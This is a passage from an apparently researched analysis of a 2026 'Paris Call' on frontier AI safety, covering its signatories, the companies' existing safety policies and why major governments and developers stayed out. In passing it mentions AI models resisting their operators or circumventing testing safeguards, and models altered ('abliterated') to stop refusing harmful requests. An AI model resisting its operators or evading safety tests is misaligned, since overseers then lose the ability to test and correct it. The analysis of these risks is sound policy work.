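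The absence of the civil-society groups looks more deliberate, because the Dutch ministry left out the whole category. It introduced its list as one of heads of state and government and CEOs, and an official who took this literally would have stopped after the companies. But the omission makes the declaration slightly strange, because "policy makers, researchers and developers" all commit to the common framework for evaluation, and nobody on the Dutch list signed specifically as a researcher.

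Canada gives a person's name beside each group, which it does not do for companies:

- LawZero (Yoshua Bengio), a non-profit organisation in Montreal that researches safer ways of building AI;
- SaferAI (Henry Papadatos), a French organisation that assesses how well developers manage risks;
- AI Safety Connect (Nicolas Miailhe), which brings together diplomats, companies and safety researchers;
- Ifri (Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde), a French institute for the study of international relations.

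There is no good reason to doubt these four signatures. Canada is unlikely to have made up four signatories and a representative for each, and at least one of those representatives, Bengio, was at the meeting.

### What the six undisputed governments bring

France and Canada have the most to contribute to a common method of testing. Both have a government institute for AI safety, and both helped found the international network on AI measurement and evaluation that the Paris Call mentions. Britain and Japan are also founding members of the network, so if their signatures are genuine, four signatory governments have this kind of experience instead of two. France and Canada are also the only two of the six with a home-grown AI company on the lists, Mistral AI for France and Cohere for Canada.

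France also hosted the meeting and chaired the G7, and Macron presented the outcome as a success for his three priorities. Canada published the text sooner. Its Prime Minister released it in English and French among his official statements, under the title "Joint declaration", with the signatories at the top.

The Paris Call cites Norway and Finland's September appeal on frontier models, so the two countries gave up little by signing and gained some recognition from France for the appeal. But more than twenty countries had joined the appeal and at most nine governments signed in Paris, so at least a dozen of the appeal's supporters are on neither list.

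The Netherlands has unusual influence over AI because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. That influence has no direct role in the Paris Call, which does not deal with chips or the export of chip-making equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry published the text on Government.nl as a "diplomatic statement", without comment. The Dutch title, "Declaration", is arguably more accurate than "Call", since the signatories mostly describe what they will do themselves rather than call on others to act.

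Bahrain is the only one of the six outside Europe and North America. It holds a seat on the UN Security Council for 2026 and 2027, and the Paris Call cites the Council's September meeting on AI. If Canada's list is complete, Bahrain is the only Asian government that signed, and no African government did. If the Dutch list is right, Japan and a West African country also signed.

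## What kinds of AI companies signed?

Only two of the ten companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are certainly frontier developers. Microsoft and Mistral AI are borderline cases. The other six make smaller or more specialised models, or mainly host other people's models. The promises for frontier developers therefore apply to only two to four of the ten.

| Company | Country | Main business | Frontier developer? |
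|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | The Claude models | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | The GPT models and ChatGPT | Yes |
| Microsoft | United States | Software and cloud computing; hosts many models and trains some | Borderline |
| Mistral AI | France | General models, many with open weights | Borderline |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for businesses | Probably not |
| Domyn | Italy | Models for banks, governments and heavy industry | Not yet |
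| Sakana AI | Japan | Research on combining and improving existing models | Probably not |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | The FLUX image models | No |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Videos with artificial presenters | No |
| Hugging Face | United States, with French founders | A website where people share models | No |

Every G7 country has at least one company on the list, so the French organisers probably chose which companies to invite partly by nationality. The list also includes a company best known for corporate training videos, which they would probably not have invited on technical strength alone.

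### Anthropic and OpenAI

All the developers' promises apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, though the paragraph on removing safeguards applies only partly to Anthropic. OpenAI has released some open-weight models, including gpt-oss in August 2025, so that paragraph concerns its own products. Anthropic has not published the weights of any Claude model, so for Anthropic the paragraph is mainly about people who trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

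Both companies keep their strongest models on servers that they own or rent, so they can carry out the shutdown promise. They can end a training run, withdraw a model from their own staff or cut off customers. Anthropic suspended customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but that did not test whether it could stop models at work inside its own systems, which the promise also covers.

### What Anthropic's own policy already required

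Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, already covers much of what developers promised in Paris. Under it, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on what its models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm, what precautions it takes and how much risk remains. It redacts some details, such as training methods and the names of partner organisations. These reports should easily satisfy the promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks.

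Anthropic also aims to have independent reviewers examine the reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy. The Trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Reviewing a company's report is a weaker check than testing its model, but Anthropic has also let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release.

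The policy is less firm on internal monitoring. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. It also wants its own red team to become better than the outsiders it pays at finding ways around its safeguards. The company sets such goals in a public roadmap and grades its own progress, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. This is close to the Paris wording, in which developers are "committed to working on" their governance.

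Anthropic has gone further than the Paris text on reporting channels for staff. It prohibits retaliation against staff who report breaches of its safety rules, and in 2026 it added more channels and a way to make informal inquiries.

The shutdown promise may add the most. Developers promised in Paris to have a tested means of stopping a model quickly. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but that freedom does not by itself provide such a means.

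Anthropic's experience also shows how easily a company can change a policy it wrote for itself. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. It made a much larger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of the policy had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

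*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is fairly sympathetic to the rewrite. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not keep, but thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the changes and how other companies react. The Paris Call's promises are weaker than the ones Anthropic gave up, but they have the small advantage that Anthropic cannot rewrite them on its own.

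### OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies

Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in 2023, and GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere all have one.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks whether its models could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the improvement of AI itself. A model that reaches the "high" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. The framework therefore covers models that no customer has used, as the Paris Call does. However, it allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also publishes a system card, a report on tests and risks, with each major release, and has let outside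 groups such as METR and Apollo Research test models. It was therefore already doing much of what it promised in Paris on disclosure and evaluation.

Under its February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft checks its models for dangerous abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. On paper, this is firmer than the Paris Call, whose signatories promise to have the means to stop a model but do not promise to use them.

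For all three companies, the Paris Call mostly repeats existing policy on disclosure and testing. But a written policy does not prove that a company follows it, and the companies judge most of the important questions themselves, including whether a model has reached a dangerous level. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. The common evaluation framework in the Paris Call could help with that if someone builds it.

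### Microsoft and Mistral AI

Microsoft trains general-purpose models, but it is more important as a distributor. It built much of its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, and it sells access to models from many developers through its cloud service. When a hosted model misbehaves, Microsoft can stop the copies running on its machines, even if another company trained the model. The shutdown promise doesn't strictly require this, because only developers make that promise, but a sensible reading would include it, since the signatories also accept responsibility "based on their role in this ecosystem".

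Mistral AI, based in Paris, is the strongest European developer of general-purpose models. It counts as a frontier developer only if the term includes companies that trail the leaders. It competes with the leaders for the same customers and has released very large models, such as Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but its models have generally been less capable than the best American ones. Mistral also signed the Frontier Safety Commitments in Seoul, so it would be awkward for the company to deny that the developers' promises apply to it.

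Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3, so it can stop only the copies that it runs itself.

### Cohere, Domyn and Sakana AI

These three companies sell AI that does not depend on the largest American developers, and such AI has become more attractive since the Americans' intervention in June. Cohere, in Toronto, makes models that companies can run on their own computers. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, is best known for research on combining existing models and on automating scientific work. It is missing from the Dutch list.

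Domyn, in Milan, is the hardest of the three to classify. In May it released Domyn Small, which is far from the frontier. The model has 10 billion parameters (weights), and Domyn (2026) presents it as suitable for organisations with limited computing resources. But in June the European Union chose a group of organisations led by Domyn to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The competition was called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, and Domyn (2026) describes the result as "Europe's frontier AI model".

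Marchandon reports in the Reuters article *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn's new model will have over 400 billion parameters and should come out by mid-2027. Marchandon also notes that size alone does not show whether a model matches the leading models.

Domyn's existing work illustrates the problem. Its Colosseum-355B model has 355 billion parameters and, according to Domyn, learned from 11 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and then from another 2 trillion. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training by multiplying parameters by tokens by six:

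6 × 355 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If the estimate is right, and the model uses all its parameters for every token, training Colosseum-355B took almost three times that many. Yet few people would list it among the most capable models. Domyn would therefore already count as a frontier developer under a test based on computing power but not under one based on ability, and the signatories chose neither test.

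Domyn can reasonably say for now that the developers' promises do not apply to it, but that will be much harder once it has released a model under the name "frontier".

### Black Forest Labs and Synthesia

Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes models that produce and edit images. Synthesia, in London, makes videos in which a lifelike artificial person speaks a script, mostly for training and company communications. Their products can do harm, for example through fake sexual images or impersonation, but the signatories concentrate on dangers that image models do not pose, such as planning a cyberattack or resisting their operators.

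Neither Black Forest Labs nor Synthesia makes general-purpose models, so the promises about frontier developers' standards don't apply to them. They made the same general commitments as other signatories on evaluation, safety standards and information about incidents. The passage on safeguards is relevant to Black Forest Labs, which has published the weights of several FLUX models. Users can retrain such a model on a modest set of pictures to produce images its developer tried to prevent. Synthesia runs its service on its own platform, so it can refuse a script or close an account.

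### Hugging Face

Hugging Face trains some small models, but its main business is a website where anyone can publish or download models, datasets and test results. Domyn, for example, released its model Domyn Small there under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

If Domyn found a dangerous flaw in this model, it could ask Hugging Face to take the page down, and Hugging Face could do so within minutes. Copies already on other people's computers would stay in use, and neither company would be breaking its commitments.

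Domyn's customers would probably see the company's inability to shut down their models as an advantage. Domyn advertises the model as a "fully owned enterprise asset", and a bank that fears losing access to an American model is unlikely to want an Italian company to be able to switch off its replacement.

Users have uploaded many models to Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, openly advertising that the models no longer refuse harmful requests. In the Paris Call, only frontier developers "acknowledge the risk" of this, and hosts don't promise to label, restrict or remove such models. Hugging Face can do all three, though researchers also have legitimate uses for altered models. A sentence about hosts would have been one of the more practical additions to the declaration.

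Hugging Face could contribute more directly to the public repository of evaluation results. It already hosts benchmarks and results for thousands of models.

### Why did they sign?

None of the ten companies seems to have explained publicly why it signed, but some of their leaders had made their views on regulation clear earlier in the year.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the G7 in June that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up rules for AI, and that safety should not be left to technology companies, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI's signing of the Paris Call in November was consistent with that, though the Call leaves much to the companies. Anthropic goes further in its own policy, which says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic also wants countries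 to harmonise their rules.

Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI is the surprising signatory, because he had publicly criticised OpenAI and Anthropic, which also signed. In June he accused his American competitors of "marketing of fear" and said that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop others from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In late September, six weeks before signing, he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

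Mistral could sign without contradicting itself because nothing in the Paris Call would make it slow down. The Call also mentions "preserving the benefits of open-weight development", which suits a company that publishes weights, and refusing a French president's invitation to sign would have embarrassed France's leading AI company. These are only plausible motives, and Mensch may have had others.

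Leading AI companies had already made a voluntary promise at the end of September, when they signed a "moral" agreement on self-regulation at the White House, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle* (2026).

### The four civil-society groups

The text that LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri signed contains no separate commitments for civil society. The four are covered by the commitments for "researchers", on a common evaluation framework and on sharing information, and by those that cover everyone. Taken literally, the text commits Ifri, a foreign-policy institute, to "ensure strict compliance" with safety standards throughout the life of a model, although Ifri has no model and no power over those who do. Stanciuc wrote that LawZero was among the research groups "supporting" the declaration, which is probably a better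 description of what all four did.

LawZero and SaferAI have the most to contribute to the technical work. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One proposed use is to estimate whether an AI agent's next action would be harmful and, if so, block it. LawZero could offer methods for dealing with loss of control. If it trained a frontier model, the developers' promises would also apply to it.

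In July 2025, SaferAI rated none of the developers it examined above "weak". Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The Paris Call does not prevent SaferAI from publishing more of these grades, and better disclosure would make them more accurate. But developers promised access only to "qualified independent evaluators", without saying who decides which ones qualify, so SaferAI's signature does not entitle it to test anyone's model.

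AI Safety Connect often holds its meetings alongside AI summits and the UN General Assembly. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who signed for Ifri, runs its centre on the geopolitics of technology. Neither organisation is likely to produce many test results for a shared repository. They are better placed to keep governments talking about the declaration and to point out when a signatory has not acted on it.

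## Which major governments stayed out, and why?

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are on neither official list of signatories. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, took part in the meeting, so his government presumably knew what the call contained when it declined to sign. Germany, Italy, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission are also missing from both lists. The Élysée does not mention any of them, or China, among the participants.

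None of these eight governments seems to have said publicly why it did not sign, and their officials do not seem to have given reporters a reason privately. Every explanation in the table is therefore an inference from what these governments have said and signed elsewhere.

| Absentee | Took part on 9 November? | Invited? | Most likely explanation (all inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through its Treasury Secretary | Yes | Prefers American-led or bilateral agreements |
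| China | Not recorded | Unknown | Outside the group France worked with; prefers the UN |
| Germany | Not recorded | Unknown, but likely | Low priority; no sign that it objected to the content |
| Italy | Not recorded | Unknown, but likely | As for Germany, with less evidence |
| European Commission | Not recorded | Unknown, but likely | May not want to sign beside companies it supervises |
| India | Not recorded | Unknown | Other priorities in AI policy |
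| South Korea | Not recorded | Unknown | Did not attend; its own policy is close to the text |
| United Arab Emirates | Not recorded | Unknown | Too little evidence to say |

The Élysée names only a few of the roughly fifty participants, so it could have left out a junior official from Germany or China. But it listed the one minister who came in place of a president, so it would probably have listed a German or Chinese minister too.

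### What the United States had refused and signed before

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Reuters reported that day that the US "did not immediately explain its reason".

JD Vance, the American vice-president, came closest to explaining why his government rejected the statement. In a speech to the summit, he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". But he was attacking regulation in general, especially Europe's, so the speech is only indirect evidence of the government's reasons.

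The subject of the 2025 Paris summit statement may have been enough to keep the United States from signing. The statement's priorities included AI that is "inclusive", "ethical" and "sustainable for people and the planet", according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The Trump administration had just begun removing diversity and climate goals from its own policies. The signatories of the Paris Call promise nothing on diversity or climate, so that objection would not apply to the call.

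A year later, the United States did endorse a summit declaration, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. China and Britain were also among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed it, by the Indian government's count. Yet at the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

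The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the New Delhi declaration was voluntary, dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits, and gave nobody the power to review American decisions. A week earlier, the United States had voted in the UN General Assembly against appointing the members of a new scientific panel on AI. The vote was 117 to 2, and only Paraguay also voted against. The administration seems willing to sign broad promises but opposes new international institutions. The Paris Call falls in between, because it creates no institution but contains more specific promises than the New Delhi declaration.

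### How short the new list is

| Text | Governments that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 or 9, depending on the list | No | No |

Germany, Italy, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates all signed both the 2025 statement and the New Delhi one, so not signing the Paris Call breaks with their recent practice. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the 2025 statement, and also names the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025), a report from the German news agency dpa, puts the number at "around 60".

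The Paris Call has few signatories mainly because few governments took part, so the comparison with 2025 understates its support among those who were asked. The 2025 summit brought together participants from over 100 countries, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Élysée recorded only ten governments at the November 2026 meeting, including France, and either six or nine of them signed.

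The summit statements were also easier to sign. The 2025 text covered AI in general, but only its civilian uses, and a government could endorse it without a policy on the most advanced models. Paris Call signatories promise to help build a common framework for testing those models and to open channels for whistleblowers. A foreign ministry would want to check these promises with several other departments before signing.

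### American policy in the autumn of 2026

By September, some AI companies were themselves asking to slow down. The Trump administration "flatly rejected" the idea, citing the race against China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, Axios). Around the time of his 25 September summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

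The White House preferred promises from AI companies to laws regulating them. Its September accord on self-regulation was only "morally binding", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

The United States was still willing to cooperate internationally. Bessent proposed a system to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal and that China did not say at first whether it accepted. After the summit, the White House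 announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up such a channel, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

The administration has also worked with its allies on standards. At the G7 in June, the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate standards worldwide, according to Curi and Caputo. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to write rules for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

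By 15 November, within a week of the Paris meeting, the United States had agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China. EconoTimes reported this in *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, citing the Financial Times. So the United States is willing to join a small group of governments in an agreement on AI, at least when it concerns competition with China.

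### Which promises would have caused trouble for Washington?

| Passage in the Paris Call | Conflict with American policy? |
|---|---|
| "Strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities | Some, because Trump does not want new regulation |
| Clearer legal responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | Probably, because it could expose American companies to more claims abroad |
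| Praise for the September "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" | Probably |
| Confidential government channels for whistleblowers | A little, as a new task for the government |
| A common framework for evaluating models | Little |
| Sharing information about serious incidents | Little |
| Means of shutting models down | Little |
| Preserving the benefits of open-weight models | None |

The administration could have agreed to the sentence on strict compliance, which sounds like the biggest obstacle, and then set no standards. But its lawyers might have worried that European officials would quote the sentence when enforcing European rules against American companies.

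The passage on liability is harder for the United States to accept. Most of the leading developers are based there, so American companies would be the most likely defendants when "harm crosses borders", as Government.nl words it. Still, signing would not have committed Washington to a new law.

The list of earlier work may have been just as awkward for the United States. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The signatories of the Paris Call do not repeat those demands, but they agree that the September appeal helped lay "the groundwork for concrete cooperation". The US administration rejects global governance of AI and would not want to sign a text containing that sentence. French diplomats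 could have removed it to win an American signature, and keeping it may mean they never expected one.

Most of the technical content fits American policy well. The United States has its own government centre for testing advanced models and helped found the international evaluation network. The promises on sharing information resemble what Bessent had offered China, although the Paris version would involve many more governments and companies. The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down, and they mention "pauses" only as one way of stopping a model's operations.

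The US administration probably stayed out because it saw little to gain from a text that France had drafted, when it could pursue the same aims through its own coalition and directly with China. No single passage in the text explains its absence. American companies that wanted to sign could do so without their government.

Another possible explanation is procedural. The United States was the only government at the meeting without its president or prime minister, and the Dutch and Canadian introductions describe the signatories as heads of state or government and chief executives. Bessent may have come to listen, with no authority to sign. But the declaration stayed open to new signatories, so this would explain why the United States did not sign on 9 November better than it would explain a lasting absence from the list.

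### China

Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting that China had not signed. There is no public evidence that France invited China to take part or showed it a draft, so the missing signature does not show that China refused.

China's record makes a refusal on principle unlikely. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and the statements from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. But it does not always sign. It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 and did not join the ministers' closing statement.

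China has also made its own proposals. In October 2023 Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for keeping AI under human control, testing it according to its level of risk and giving developing countries a larger voice. In July 2025 the Chinese government added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it offered to host in Shanghai. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance because every country has a seat there, and it objects to what it calls exclusive groups.

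The Paris Call lacks much of what a Chinese official would look for. Two of the five pieces of earlier work that the signatories cite come from the G7, and China is not a member. Nor is it a member of the evaluation network they praise. The Paris Call mentions the UN only in reference to the Security Council's September meeting. The signatories offer developing countries easier access to evaluation methods, but not the money or training that China usually emphasises.

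China would have had less difficulty with the substance. According to Mills, Xi said again in September that AI should remain "under human control", and official Chinese guidance on AI risks already covers loss of control and the misuse of open-weight models. China might have found it harder to promise to protect whistleblowers who contact the authorities, or to publish the results of evaluations.

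By the autumn, Beijing also sounded less receptive to concerns about frontier risk. In mid-September, according to Curi and Caputo, the Foreign Ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down, warned against "fear-mongering" and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI". The ministry may have suspected that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. The Paris Call does not propose a slowdown, but Chinese officials may have seen the meeting as part of the same campaign.

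By then, China had another place to discuss incidents. China and the United States agreed in September to set up their channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen later in November. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky that the notification system "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". If so, a French declaration on some of the same issues had little to offer Beijing.

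Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July dialogue, describes the United States and China moving further apart on AI. The United States wants to lead a coalition of its partners, while China prefers to work through the UN and its own new organisation. France offered neither, and a format that pleased one country would probably have put off the other.

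The most likely explanation for China's absence is that France built the declaration around the G7 and governments it already worked with, so China was never close to signing. This would no longer be the most likely explanation if a French or Chinese official disclosed that Beijing had seen the text and turned it down.

### Germany, Italy and the European Commission

Germany and Italy are the only G7 members that the Élysée did not record at the meeting. It did not record the European Union, which also attends G7 summits, either. All three were probably invited, because France presented the meeting as a follow-up to its G7 summit and it would have been odd to invite the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan without them. This is only an inference from the guest list.

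The EU's AI Act cannot explain why Germany and Italy did not sign, because Finland, France and the Netherlands are subject to the same law and did. Governments that already have binding rules for frontier models might still see a voluntary declaration as unnecessary, or fear that companies would present it as a substitute for those rules.

Germany had already accepted strong language on frontier AI when it joined the September appeal, in which leaders urged "binding safety measures", according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The version published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". Germany is therefore unlikely to have found the Paris Call too strict in November. It might have found it too weak to be worth signing, although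 Canada, Norway and Finland supported both the appeal and the Paris Call.

The law is a better explanation for the absence of the Commission, which enforces it against developers. Signing would have put the Commission's name beside OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, all of which it may one day have to investigate. The September appeal, which the Commission did join, raised no such problem because it was a statement by political leaders. The Paris Call's wording also suits the Commission poorly, because the signatories refer to "national authorities" and the Commission is not one. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but the Commission has not cited them.

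Domestic timing is a weaker explanation. In Germany, 9 November is a busy date because it is the anniversary of both the Nazi pogroms of 1938 and the fall of the Berlin Wall. But the chancellor could have joined by video, as the Japanese prime minister did from eight time zones away, sent a minister, as Trump did, or signed later. There are no reports that a political crisis or a dispute between ministries kept Germany or Italy away.

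The format is the most convincing of the three explanations. Only three days before the meeting, Intelligence Online was describing the guests as European AI practitioners and researchers. A chancellor would be unlikely to attend such a meeting, and a government that learned late that France wanted leaders and signatures would have had little time to clear a text. The only EU members that took part, Finland, France and the Netherlands, were also the only ones that signed.

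Attendance can't be the whole explanation, because Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia signed without appearing in the Élysée's record of the meeting. Germany or Italy could presumably have done the same. Perhaps neither government cared enough to hurry. France had been slow to back the September appeal that Germany joined, but nothing else suggests a rivalry between Paris and Berlin.

There is less evidence about why Italy stayed out. It passed its own national AI law in 2025, and the Italian company Domyn signed the Paris Call. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni has good relations with Trump, but Italy signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025 when the United States refused, so following the American lead may not explain its absence this time.

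Europe's fear of depending on American AI gave its governments little extra reason to sign, because a safety declaration signed by some of the companies Europe depends on does not reduce that dependence. Chan reported in June that the European Commission had just presented measures to strengthen homegrown technology, including AI. A minister with limited time for AI could reasonably have worked on something other than the declaration.

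### India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

India's absence is surprising because it co-chaired the 2025 summit with France and hosted the next one. Its government has given no reason for staying out. At the New Delhi summit, India focused on wider access to AI and practical benefits for poorer countries, which are minor themes in the Paris Call. India also decided against a separate AI law for now in its 2025 governance guidelines, so officials might have hesitated over "strict compliance". Still, India signed the 2025 statement and led the work on the 2026 one, so it would probably have listened politely to a French request, though it is unknown whether France made one.

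South Korea has the policy closest to the Paris Call of the three. It hosted the Seoul summit and is a founding member of the evaluation network. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks, so the government had little reason to object to the content. It has not explained its absence either. The simplest guess is that it stayed out because France had organised the meeting quickly and around a small group.

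The United Arab Emirates had reasons both to sign and to stay out. In February 2025 it agreed with France to finance a huge AI data centre there, which gave it a reason to please Macron. It also depends on American export licences for the advanced chips in its own data centres, which gave it a reason not to annoy Trump. But it had signed the Paris summit statement that same February, when the United States did not. Bahrain, a much smaller Gulf state that relies on the American navy for protection, signed the Paris Call even though the United States did not.

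## Which frontier developers stayed out, and why?

Google and Meta are the best-known AI developers that did not sign the Paris Call, and Stanciuc named both the day after the meeting. Amazon did not sign either, nor did SpaceX, which bought xAI, the maker of the Grok models, in February 2026. No Chinese developer signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. None of these eight companies is on the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada or the Dutch list on Government.nl.

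They seem to have missed the meeting too. The Élysée did not record any of their leaders there, though a less senior employee might have attended.

None of the eight developers seems to have commented publicly on the Paris Call, and no reporter seems to have obtained a reason from them privately. Their reasons can only be inferred, in some cases from very little evidence.

| Company | Did France invite it? | Best remaining explanation (all inferred) | Evidence |
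|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Probably | Slow internal approval, or too little to gain | Weak |
| Meta | Probably | Did not want to promise compliance with standards that European authorities choose | Weak, but the best of the eight |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Unknown | Bad relations with France | Weak |
| Amazon | Unknown | France did not ask | Very weak |
| Zhipu | Unknown, but unlikely | France did not ask | Weak |
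| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Unknown, but unlikely | France did not ask | Weak |

### What the companies had signed before

Most of the developers that stayed out have previously accepted promises like those in the Paris Call, so an objection on principle probably does not explain their absence.

The closest comparisons are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It is voluntary, but signing it has practical consequences that signing a political declaration does not, because a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

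| Company | Paris Call, 2026 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, as of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Refused |
| SpaceX (as xAI) | No | Yes | Safety and security chapter only |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
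| Domyn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Yes | No | No |

The Paris list has no company from China, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, although companies from all three made the Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies made those commitments at the summit. Besides those in the table, they were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and IBM and Inflection AI from the United States. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

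Google and Amazon have the same record on the two earlier texts as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so anyone predicting the Paris signatories from this table would have included both. When Google signed the EU code, however, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the code and the AI Act could slow down AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act's requirements. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. Neither company seems to have changed its decision since. These are the only reasons any of the absentees has given for rejecting a comparable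 text, and they are about the code rather than the Paris Call.

Several absentees have also made voluntary promises on narrower subjects. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's social network X, which now also belongs to SpaceX. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed the accord, which covers deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections.

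Executives from Google, Meta and xAI also attended the White House meeting in late September 2026 that produced the accord on self-regulation, as did executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, according to Ecorazzi's *Tech giants agree to voluntary AI safety rules*. So three of the absentees were willing at least to discuss voluntary rules with their competitors six weeks before the Paris meeting.

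### Did the companies follow their governments?

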